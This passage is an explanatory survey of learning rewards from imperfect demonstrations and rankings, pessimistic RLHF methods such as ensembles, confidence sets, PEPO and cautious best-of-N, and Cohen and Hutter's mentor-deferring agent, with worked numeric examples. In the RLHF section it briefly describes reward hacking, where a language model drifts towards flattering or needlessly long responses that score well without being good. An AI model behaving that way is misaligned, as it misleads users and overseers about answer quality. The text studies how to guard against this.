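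If the owner disliked having papers cleared, policy A would beat B by at least 3. That contradicts the 0.5, so the robot can rule out a negative weight on papers. The same mixture of A and B as when both signs were known then guarantees a gain of 5/7 over the first demonstrator. Copying the second person would guarantee only 3/7. The robot can't guarantee a gain over the second person, because B is optimal under some of the remaining rewards.

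Tightening ε for a single demonstrator can't raise v* against that demonstrator, but the second person's limit can, because it rules out rewards under which the first demonstrator is optimal. If the limit is false and the owner wants the papers left alone, the robot's mixture can lose up to 5/7.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) study this approach in general in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*. Each demonstrator has a declared upper limit on its suboptimality, and the learner keeps only the rewards under which every demonstrator is within its limit. The paper scales rewards to be nonnegative and sum to 1 over all state-action pairs, and describes each policy by the share of its discounted visits that goes to each pair.

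Adding a demonstrator can never enlarge the set. It shrinks the set exactly when the declared limit is lower than the demonstrator's largest suboptimality under any reward still in it. A simpler condition is sufficient:

```
declared limit  <  (share of visits to new pairs) / (number of pairs already visited)
```

If earlier demonstrators covered 50 pairs and the new one spends 20 percent of its visits elsewhere, a limit below 0.2/50 = 0.004 on the new one's shortfall shrinks the set of possible rewards. Such a limit excludes the reward that is 1/50 on each of the 50 pairs and zero elsewhere, under which all the earlier demonstrators are optimal but the new one falls short by 0.004.

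Kim and colleagues then bound how suboptimal the truly best policy can be under any reward that remains. One of their two theorems is useful when some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost like the best policy. The other applies even when no demonstrator is close to optimal. Suppose a demonstrator's declared limit on suboptimality is 0.2. Under some wrong reward, another policy beats the truly best policy by 0.1, and the truly best policy beats this demonstrator by 0.25. The demonstrator would then be 0.35 short of optimal, which exceeds the limit, so the learner can discard that reward.

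With enough different demonstrators, the learner can rule out every seriously wrong reward this way. The theorem requires the declared limits to be both true and nearly exact, and a designer can't check its conditions without knowing the best policy.

Even complete recovery doesn't make v* positive in this set, because a constant reward respects every limit and makes all policies tie. Recovery does ensure that the truly best policy is optimal under every remaining reward, so that policy is never worse than a demonstrator and may be better. To avoid a constant reward, Kim and colleagues use a further piece of information, a baseline policy known to be bad, and choose the reward that most favours the demonstrators over it.

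The experiment used a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals that act as shortcuts. In one case, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, so the twentieth was optimal. In the other, each demonstrator knew only one portal, and no two knew the same one. The table shows how far the truly best policy falls short under the inferred reward, averaged over 20 maps. The baseline is a maximum-entropy method, which fits one reward to all the recorded choices.

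| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 demonstrator | With 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing knowledge | Kim and colleagues | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasing knowledge | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | Kim and colleagues | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The last two rows are the most interesting because the improvement came from combining demonstrators who all performed poorly on their own. But a constant reward would score a perfect 0 on this measure, so a low score doesn't prove that a planner using the reward would find the best policy.

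Kim and colleagues' language-model experiment used arithmetic questions that require a chain of calls to five tools, such as "add" and "divide". Each of five simulated demonstrators used one tool correctly and wrote a placeholder for the others. The researchers trained a scoring model, built on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, and checked how often it scored the correct answer above one with a single wrong tool name. The success rate rose from 0.637 with one demonstrator to 0.752 with five, whereas the maximum-entropy method averaged 0.323.

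That method probably did worse than chance because most of the demonstrated tool names were placeholders, which it learned to reward. Kim and colleagues' method also received a baseline answer made up entirely of placeholders, with an instruction to score it low. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the value of the declared limits from that of the baseline. The experiment tested only the scoring model, without training a policy on it.

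If a declared limit is too low, the learner may discard the true reward. The designer can detect the mistake if no reward fits all the limits, but otherwise may get no warning. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while monitoring validation performance, which requires some independent evidence of what good performance is.

### Teachers with slightly different goals

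Imperfect demonstrators may also differ in what they want. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*, Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia (2021) assume that each teacher acts optimally for a personal reward. Each teacher's reward weights equal a shared set of true weights plus random noise, and the learner should do well under the true weights.

The benchmark for the learner is a uniform mixture of the teachers' policies. With enough teachers, feature matching achieves a return close to the mixture's. For two features, a discount factor of 0.9 and 95 percent confidence, the formula for the number of teachers requires about 53,000 to reduce the difference in return to 1.

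The mixture is approximately optimal when the noise is small. A gap between the mixture and the optimal policy usually remains no matter how many teachers there are, because many of them follow policies that are suboptimal under the true weights. In the worst case, this gap grows in proportion to the number of features.

Noothigattu and colleagues also prove that in some environments no algorithm can be sure of beating the mixture, even if it knows exactly how often teachers choose each policy. Their example has one state and three actions, and a third of the teachers choose each action. Different true weights can produce these same frequencies but make different actions best. Suppose the best action earns 1 and the other two earn 0.8. In the worst case, the best action is the one the learner uses least, which is at most a third of the time. The learner then earns at most 0.87, the same as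 the mixture.

This doesn't contradict the recovery theorem of Kim and colleagues, because their learner has more information. If the learner were told that one group of teachers was exactly optimal and the other two were 0.2 short of optimal, it would know the best action immediately. It has no such limits on how far the like-minded teachers fall short. Known signs are also harder to justify here, since some teachers may like a feature that others dislike.

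In single-state problems the learner can sometimes beat the average teacher. Noothigattu and colleagues assume Gaussian noise and look for the true weights that would produce the observed frequencies. They simulated 500 teachers choosing between three options. Their algorithm almost always found the best option, even when fewer teachers chose it than either alternative. It failed mainly when almost nobody chose the best option or the noise was very large.

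This algorithm depends on the shape of the noise. A wrong guess about the size of the noise only rescales the inferred weights, but if all the teachers share a bias, the algorithm treats the bias as part of the true goal. Feature matching is safer in that case because it still earns about as much as the average teacher under any true weights of bounded size, although the average teacher may be far from optimal.

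### Ranked demonstrations

Rankings can also reveal the signs of weights, because they provide inequalities. If the household robot's owner prefers a run with feature totals (4, 3) to one with (4, 1), the weight on papers must be positive. If the robot already knows that watering is good, it can then guarantee a gain of 5/7. If the owner misremembers and reverses the ranking, the robot infers the wrong sign.

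T-REX, which Daniel Brown and colleagues introduced in 2019, learns a reward from ranked demonstrations and then plans for it. The probability that a person prefers run j to run i is

```
P(j preferred to i) = exp(r(j)) / ( exp(r(i)) + exp(r(j)) )
```

where r(i) is the total reward of run i. T-REX looks for the reward that makes the observed ranking most likely. If a driver's three runs had nine, six and three crashes, and a person ranked them in that order from worst to best, the learned reward may penalise crashes. A planner would then aim for no crashes at all, which none of the demonstrations achieved. But if the runs with fewer crashes were also slower, a reward for driving slowly fits the ranking equally well, and a planner using it might park the car.

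A learner is guaranteed to beat its best demonstrator if the learned reward is accurate enough and the demonstrator is far enough from optimal. Suppose that, after rescaling, the learned reward is within e of the true reward at every step. The best policy for the learned reward is then at most 2e/(1 − γ) short of optimal, as with Syed and Schapire's representation error, so it beats any demonstrator that falls short by more than this. With γ = 0.9 and e = 0.05, the guarantee holds if the best demonstrator is more than 1 short of optimal. A correct ranking doesn't guarantee that e is small.

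D-REX, a later version, doesn't need a person to rank anything. It clones the demonstrator's policy, adds increasing amounts of random noise, and assumes that noisier runs are worse. That assumption is reasonable for a competent demonstrator but could fail badly for the driver in Syed and Schapire's experiment who tried to hit other cars. Adding noise to that driver's policy might make it hit fewer cars, and D-REX would then rank the most destructive driving highest.

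Kim and colleagues show that a ranking method can infer the wrong reward even when every comparison is true. Their example has three actions, of which the first is best. One demonstrator always takes the first action, and a fourth always takes the third. For a suitable choice of the example's parameter, the other two take the first action 1 percent of the time and otherwise take the second. The data contain only three comparisons, which rank each of the other demonstrators above the fourth. In two of them, the higher-ranked demonstrator mostly takes the second action, and the most likely reward gives that action 1 and the best action 0.

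This counterexample depends on a missing comparison. If the data also showed that the best demonstrator was better than one of the two middling ones, the most likely reward would favour the first action. Kim and colleagues' method handles this case because it is given a declared limit of zero for the best demonstrator, which the ranking method is not given. The example is a good reason to collect comparisons between the top demonstrators as well as between good and bad ones.

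### Questions and demonstrations chosen to inform

A learner that can ask questions can request a useful comparison instead of waiting for one. Suppose the household robot knows that both features are good and asks whether the owner prefers policy A or policy B. The owner prefers A exactly when watering has a weight above 4/7. A true answer reduces the smallest worst-case regret the robot can achieve from 12/7 to zero, because the robot then knows which policy is best.

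The guaranteed gain over the demonstrator is still 5/7. The least favourable weights, (4/7, 3/7), make the owner indifferent, so they fit either answer. More generally, if W is convex, no yes-or-no question is certain to raise v*, because at least one answer leaves the least favourable reward in W and so leaves v* unchanged.

Questions about signs can do better because the set of possible rewards isn't convex. Asking whether the owner likes having papers cleared separates the opposite rewards that cancel when the sign is unknown. If the answer is yes, v* rises from 0 to 5/7. If it is no, v* rises to 1, because policy A waters more than the demonstrator and clears fewer papers. If the answer is wrong, the robot can lose 5/7 after a yes and 1 after a no.

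Active inverse reward design, which Sören Mindermann and colleagues proposed in 2018, applies the same idea to written reward functions. The program selects a small set of candidates, and the designer chooses the one that would work best in the training environment. The set is selected so that this choice is likely to be informative. Like the original method, it may reveal little about features missing from the training environment, such as lava.

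People can also choose their demonstrations to be informative. Suppose an hour of watering is worth 5 to the owner, an hour of clearing papers 4, and an hour of dusting 1. An owner who maximises her own return spends the whole hour watering, which doesn't show how clearing papers compares with dusting. If she waters for 40 minutes and clears papers for 20, she gives up 0.33 of her return, but a robot that learns from this that she prefers clearing papers to dusting will clear papers in a house without plants, which is worth 3 more per hour than dusting.

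Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described this situation in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a game in which a person and a robot share the person's reward but only the person knows it. They showed that reward-maximising demonstrations are generally not the best way to teach. But the robot has to model the person as teaching. If it assumes she is maximising her return, it will conclude that watering and clearing papers are equally valuable, since an optimal demonstrator would divide her time only between equally good tasks.

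Sometimes the learner can change the situation and observe how someone responds. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, study a leader who commits to a policy and a follower who responds to it. The leader knows its own reward but not the follower's, and wants a policy that works well once the follower adapts.

Suppose a ranger patrols the east or west of a park and a poacher chooses where to hunt. If the ranger always divides patrols equally and the poacher hunts equally on both sides, the poacher may be avoiding the ranger or following the ranger to the animals, because both preferences produce the same behaviour on average. More observations of this policy don't help, but patrolling only the east does, because a poacher avoiding the ranger would go west and one following the ranger would go east. Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games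 no single fixed policy gives the leader (here, the ranger) enough information, even with unlimited data.

Active learning has limits as well. With d features and K observations, they construct games in which every adaptive learner has an expected loss, for at least one possible follower, of at least

```
(largest reward) × √(d/K) / 44
```

With 32 features and 3,200 observations, the bound is only about 0.2 percent of the leader's largest reward, but halving the guaranteed loss can take four times as many observations. The active algorithm matches this rate up to logarithmic factors. However, its guarantee requires an initial exploration phase whose length grows exponentially with how sharply the follower responds to its reward. In a simulated anti-poaching task, the algorithm roughly matched or beat every alternative tested, including some that learned from an expert pair of policies already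 in equilibrium.

These results measure the leader's regret and don't involve a demonstrator to beat. They also assume that the follower always responds to the announced policy in the same noisy but reward-seeking way. A poacher who realised that the ranger was experimenting could spend a few weeks hunting somewhere he didn't actually prefer, and the ranger would then plan the real patrols around a wrong estimate of the poacher's reward.

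## Worst-case caution in language models and in agents with a mentor

Developers of language models also learn rewards from rankings, because nobody can write down a reward function for a good answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose the better of two responses to the same prompt. A neural network called a reward model learns to predict these choices, usually with the same formula that T-REX uses for ranked demonstrations. The developer then trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

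This training starts from a reference policy, the language model as it was beforehand, usually after learning to imitate good answers. The reference policy replaces the demonstrator from earlier sections. Each response counts as a single action, so a policy's return is the average reward of its responses.

The reward model is most accurate on responses similar to those that people compared. Training can push the language model towards other responses that score well without being good, which is called reward hacking. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) lists flattery and needless length among the documented forms of reward hacking.

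### The reference policy as a fallback

A cautious developer can keep several reward models that all fit the preference data. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) proposes training the policy to do well under the worst reward model in such a set S, relative to the reference policy:

```
max over π  of  min over r in S  of  [ average r under π  −  average r under π_ref ]
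```

The reference policy has a margin of zero whichever reward model the adversary picks, so the maximum can't be below zero. If S contains the true reward and training finds the maximum, the new policy is at least as good as the reference policy. This is Syed and Schapire's game again, so the same rule for v* applies. A gain is guaranteed exactly when the reference policy is suboptimal under every blend of rewards in S. The guarantee applies to the average over all prompts, so the new policy may still do worse on some of them.

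The guarantee depends on subtracting the reference policy's reward. Preferences only compare responses to the same prompt, so adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change how well the reward function fits the data. Without the subtraction, these constants could change the learner's choice, as they did in the two-route problem.

### Why thin data keeps the learner close

The set S usually comes from statistics. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) takes the reward weights that best fit the comparisons and adds all the weights near them, so that the set contains the true weights with a chosen probability. If the reward is linear in features of the response and the set is an ellipsoid, the worst-case margin has a simple formula:

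```
worst-case margin  =  θ̂·d  −  b·√( d·Σ⁻¹d )
```

Here θ̂ is the best-fitting weight vector, d is the difference in average features between the new policy and the reference policy, and b sets the size of the ellipsoid. The matrix Σ measures how much the compared responses differed in each feature, summed over all comparisons. If the responses rarely differed in some feature, Σ is small in that direction and the penalty for changing that feature is large.

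For example, suppose 100 comparisons put the weight on length at 0.8, give or take 1. A policy that raises length by one unit gains 0.8 according to the estimate but loses 0.2 in the worst case, so the learner keeps the reference policy's length. With 400 similar comparisons, the uncertainty falls to 0.5, and the same change gains at least 0.3. If no compared pair differed in length, nothing limits the weight on it, so the learner has to match the reference policy's average length exactly, even if the reference policy's answers are much too long.

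According to *Dual Active Learning*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao proved in 2023 that a learner that simply trusts the estimate θ̂ may fail when the responses in the data came from a poor policy. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) argues that, for linear rewards, the penalty it adds during training is equivalent to planning for the worst reward in a confidence set.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) explains that a pessimistic learner can compete with any policy whose responses the data cover well. Without pessimism, a learner may do much worse than even a well-covered policy unless the data cover every policy it could have chosen.

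More comparisons reduce the possible loss only slowly. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2023) studies pessimistic multi-step planning that learns from people's choices, and proves that the gap between the resulting policy and the best one shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the amount of data.

### Penalties for distance and penalties for doubt

Ordinary RLHF already has a penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point:

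```
maximise  (average r̂ under π)  −  β·KL(π, π_ref)
```

The KL divergence is the average logarithm of how much more likely the new policy makes its responses than the reference policy does. The best policy gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref · exp(r̂/β), so a large β keeps it close to the reference policy. The KL penalty does not depend on how certain the rewards are.

Suppose the reference policy gives three responses equally often, and an ensemble of ten reward models scores them. All ten give the plain response a score of 0 and response B a score of 1. Eight give response C a score of 2 and two give it −3, so its average is also 1. With β = 1 and the average score as the reward, the new policy gives B and C 42 percent of the time each, although two of the ten models score C far below the plain response.

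Hahami and colleagues treat doubt about the reward separately. Their adversary can shift probability towards the reward models with low scores, but pays a charge for doing so, whereas CVaR limits the shift with a cap. With τ as the size of the charge, the score becomes

```
cautious score  =  −τ · log( average over reward models of exp(−r/τ) )
```

With τ = 1, C's score falls to −1.42. B's stays at 1 because the models agree on B. With the same β as before, the new policy gives B 69 percent of the time and C 6 percent.

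As τ grows, the cautious score approaches the average, and as τ shrinks, it approaches the lowest score in the ensemble. Developers often use a simpler rule, which subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average. Hahami and colleagues show that this rule is exact when the scores follow a bell curve and the multiple is 1/(2τ). The scores for C don't follow one:

| τ | Cautious score for C | Average minus variance/(2τ) |
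|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| 1 | −1.42 | −1.00 |
| 0.25 | −2.60 | −7.00 |

In the last row, the variance rule gives a score far below −3, the lowest score that any of the ten models assigned. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the rule for small ensembles, because a few models give even less information about the rest of the distribution than about its variance. With five models, even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71 percent.

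They set τ equal to β by default, but say the two have distinct roles and need not be equal. Their paper contains no experiments, so it is unclear how well this default works.

The two penalties also give different guarantees. With the KL penalty alone, the new policy beats the reference policy by at least β·KL under r̂, because the optimizer could have chosen the reference policy, which has a penalty of zero. This doesn't guarantee any improvement under the true reward. If the worst-case margin over S replaces the average of r̂, the new policy beats the reference policy by at least β·KL under every reward in S.

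Some methods that keep a model close to its data are also forms of worst-case caution. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) treats penalties for leaving the data-collecting policy as a special case of penalties for uncertainty. In 2024, Liu and colleagues started from a game against an adversarial reward and derived the supervised loss, a familiar training term that trains a language model to keep given answers likely. A developer who uses this term is therefore planning for an unfavourable reward, even though the term looks like plain imitation.

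None of these methods can detect an error that all the reward models share. If every model in the ensemble scores long answers too highly, the scores agree and the cautious score stays high. Hahami and colleagues also cite evidence that taking the lowest score can do worse than averaging when the ensemble is small or its members are too similar.

### Agreement between several policies

Barla and colleagues combine both kinds of caution without training a separate reward model. They build on Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons directly. In DPO, the ratio between the new policy's probability for a response and the reference policy's probability acts as an implicit reward. Their method, PEPO, has three steps:

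1. Split the comparisons into separate subsets and train one policy on each.
2. For each response, take the lowest probability that any of these policies gives it, after a correction that puts their implicit rewards on a common scale.
3. Rescale these lowest probabilities so that they sum to 1.

Suppose one policy gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, while another gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. Without the correction, the combined policy takes the lower probability for each response, which gives 0.5, 0.1 and 0, and rescales these to sum to 1. It then gives A 83 percent of the time, B 17 percent of the time, and C never.

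There are too many possible responses to list and rescale, so PEPO draws a response from one of the policies and accepts it with a probability that depends on how likely it is under the others. In this example, PEPO accepts 60 percent of the responses it draws. The more the policies disagree, the more responses it has to draw before it accepts one.

Barla and colleagues prove that, for a finite list of prompts and responses, PEPO needs data that cover only the policy it is compared with, whereas DPO needs data that cover all policies. They also report that PEPO consistently outperformed DPO on three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and did well on one with 34 billion.

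### Caution when choosing among answers

A developer can also use a reward model without further training through best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and returns the one with the highest score. Drawing more responses raises the chance of getting a good one, but also the chance of getting one that the reward model overrates. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) constructs a case in which the loss is at least a constant times the smaller of 1 and √N·ε, where ε is the reward model's typical error. With ε = 0.05, this lower bound grows until N reaches 400.

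One remedy is to return the response with the highest lower confidence bound on its reward. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) proves that this rule's shortfall also shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measure doubt differently. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses from the language model. The network predicts badly on unusual responses, so they subtract a multiple of its error from the reward model's score. They trained the network on prompts from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and tested it on new GSM8K problems, harder mathematics (MATH-500) and a mixed set of reasoning tasks (BBH-Hard). A language model with 3 billion parameters wrote up to 512 responses per problem. The table gives the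 percentage of correct answers, first at the best number of responses (N) and then at N = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BBH-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3, then 71.5 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 17.3, then 1.7 |
| Penalty only | 81.3, then 80.3 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 22.9, then 22.1 |
| Both | 82.6, then 81.1 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. On the two harder sets, the best results came from ignoring the reward model and picking the most typical response. The reward model was evidently too unreliable there to help, even when combined with typicality.

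Yu and colleagues' penalty measures how unfamiliar a response looks, not how much plausible rewards disagree about it. They describe it as pessimism about rewards, but it is therefore closer to a penalty for leaving the reference policy. The choice of features still mattered. When they used a random network's features instead, accuracy on GSM8K at N = 512 never exceeded 74.9 percent.

Part of the gain may also come from formatting. In one example from the paper, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer in the wrong format first out of 1,000. The penalty moved that answer to 996th and raised a short, correct answer in the required format from 976th to first. Familiarity is a good guide in such cases, but the penalty would also count against a correct answer written in an unusual way.

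### Learning from correct answers

Developers can also train a language model on correct answers instead of comparisons. The usual method is maximum likelihood, which finds the policy that makes the demonstrated answers most probable. Its guarantees assume that the demonstrator's policy belongs to a known, limited class. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead assumes that the reward belongs to a known class. The learner has a list R of possible marking schemes, one of which is right, and the demonstrator may choose among the correct answers in any way.

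Maximum likelihood can fail when the demonstrations fit more than one marking scheme. Suppose every demonstrated answer is in metric units. One scheme accepts only metric answers, and the other accepts both metric and imperial ones. Because the demonstrations fit both schemes, a maximum-likelihood policy may answer a new question in imperial units, which is wrong if the stricter scheme is the true one. Joshi and colleagues prove that, for any number of examples, there are cases like this in which almost all of the policy's answers are wrong. A cautious learner would answer in metric units, which both schemes accept.

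When the demonstrations are always correct, their method starts with equal weights on all the schemes and handles each question as follows:

1. Give the answer that is correct under the schemes with the largest total weight.
2. Look at the demonstrated answer and discard every scheme that marks it wrong.
3. Double the weight of each remaining scheme that marks the learner's own answer wrong.

The learner can make only a few mistakes, even though it never finds out whether its answers were right. The total weight can't increase, because the schemes that accept the learner's answer weigh at least as much as those that accept the demonstrated one. Each mistake doubles the weight of the true scheme, so after M mistakes that weight is 2^M, which can't exceed the starting total of |R|, the number of schemes. With a million schemes, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes, however many questions it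 sees.

For new questions from the same source, the method mixes the policies it used during learning. The mixture performs nearly as well as the demonstrator under every reward in R for which the demonstrations meet the assumed standard. With a million schemes and 95 percent confidence, the method's formula gives about 7,700 correct demonstrations as enough to reduce the error rate to 5 percent. If the demonstrator may be arbitrarily bad, a version with smaller weight changes needs about 1.9 million examples to come within 5 percentage points of the demonstrator.

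The guarantee is only that the learner will do nearly as well as the demonstrator. Joshi and colleagues note that Syed and Schapire's algorithm can solve the same problem by treating each marking scheme as a feature. The rule for v* then applies here too, so v* is zero if any scheme accepts every answer.

The method also keeps a separate weight for every scheme. A reward model with only 1,000 parameters of 32 bits each could represent 2³²⁰⁰⁰ schemes. For a 5 percent error rate, the formula would require about 10 million correct demonstrations. Collecting those is conceivable, but no computer could store 2³²⁰⁰⁰ weights.

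### An agent that defers to a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) applies worst-case caution to an agent that receives rewards as it acts but doesn't know how the world works. The agent considers many world models, each of which predicts the observations and rewards that would follow any sequence of actions. It updates the models' probabilities as it learns. It can also hand any decision to a mentor, such as a person or a policy known to be safe.

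The parameter β now measures pessimism, and lies between 0 and 1. The agent takes the most probable world models, in order, until their total probability exceeds β. It then plans for the worst of them. For example, suppose it has three world models and a choice between a routine and an untried shortcut:

| World model | Probability | Value of routine | Value of shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
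| 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0 |

With β = 0.85, the agent considers only the first two models and takes the shortcut, which is worth at least 0.8 in both. With β = 0.95, it considers all three and keeps to the routine. The shortcut has an expected value of 0.79, so the extra pessimism lowers the agent's expected value by 0.19.

To decide whether to defer, the agent samples one world model and one model of the mentor according to their probabilities, then calculates the value the mentor would achieve. It defers if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount. For example, if that amount is uniform between 0 and 2, the mentor's value is 0.8 and the agent's worst-case value is 0.6, the agent defers 10 percent of the time. It also defers whenever its own worst-case value is zero.

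Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the long run, the agent's policy is worth at least as much as the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring falls to zero. Both results hold for every β below 1, but they are limits and don't show how long the agent takes to reach them or how much it loses on the way.

### Events that have never happened

The main safety result concerns any event E that has not yet happened. For each such event, the agent's list contains a world model that matches the true world until E occurs and then gives zero reward forever. As long as E hasn't happened, the two models make the same predictions, so no evidence can make the gloomy one less probable relative to the true one. If β is high enough, the gloomy model is always among those the agent considers. Any action that causes E then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses something else or defers. The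 probability that it never causes E for the first time is at least

```
1 − (1 − β) / (c·w)
```

Here w is the initial probability of the true world model, and c is the gloomy model's initial probability divided by w. If w = 0.01 and c = 0.001, the designer needs β = 0.9999999 for a 99 percent guarantee. Letting the mentor act alone at first can raise w. If w reaches 0.5, a β of 0.999995 is enough.

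The designer doesn't have to describe E or even think of it in advance, a large advantage over listing forbidden outcomes. But the agent also avoids good events that have never happened. The mentor can still cause E, and once E has happened, the theorem no longer guarantees that the agent won't cause it.

The theorems assume that the agent's list includes the true world and the mentor's policy, and that actual rewards stay above some fixed positive level. They also assume that a program can check whether E has happened, under the same limits on computing time and memory that define the list. Using a list of all computable worlds makes the first assumption easy to accept but the calculation infeasible. Even the approximate planner that Cohen and Hutter write out goes through every possible history up to some horizon. With a discount factor of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.01, the horizon is 44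 steps, which gives 10⁴⁴ histories if each step has ten possible outcomes.

### Whether the agent can exceed its mentor

The agent can do better than its mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin at every step, earning 1 for heads and 1/2 for tails, so it averages 0.75. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's long-run share of heads is above one half for any β, so it earns more than the mentor. The agent can improve here because it sees the rewards for both actions, which a learner with only demonstrations does not.

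Both actions in this example are ones the mentor takes. As β approaches 1, the probability that the agent ever does something the mentor would never do goes to zero, provided a program within the same limits can tell which actions those are. A highly pessimistic agent can therefore choose better among the mentor's actions, but is unlikely to discover a much better one that the mentor never tries. Cohen and Hutter accept this loss because an agent must explore to be sure of eventually finding the best policy, and they cite an earlier proof that this exploration can't be safe in general environments.

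For harder tasks, Cohen and Hutter offer only an informal argument. People often miss patterns that their own observations make 99 percent certain, and an agent with β = 0.99 should be able to use many of these. They therefore expect such an agent to modestly outperform a human mentor, but they leave the comparison to experiments. Those experiments would need an approximation of the agent that a computer can run, and the guarantees might not hold for it.
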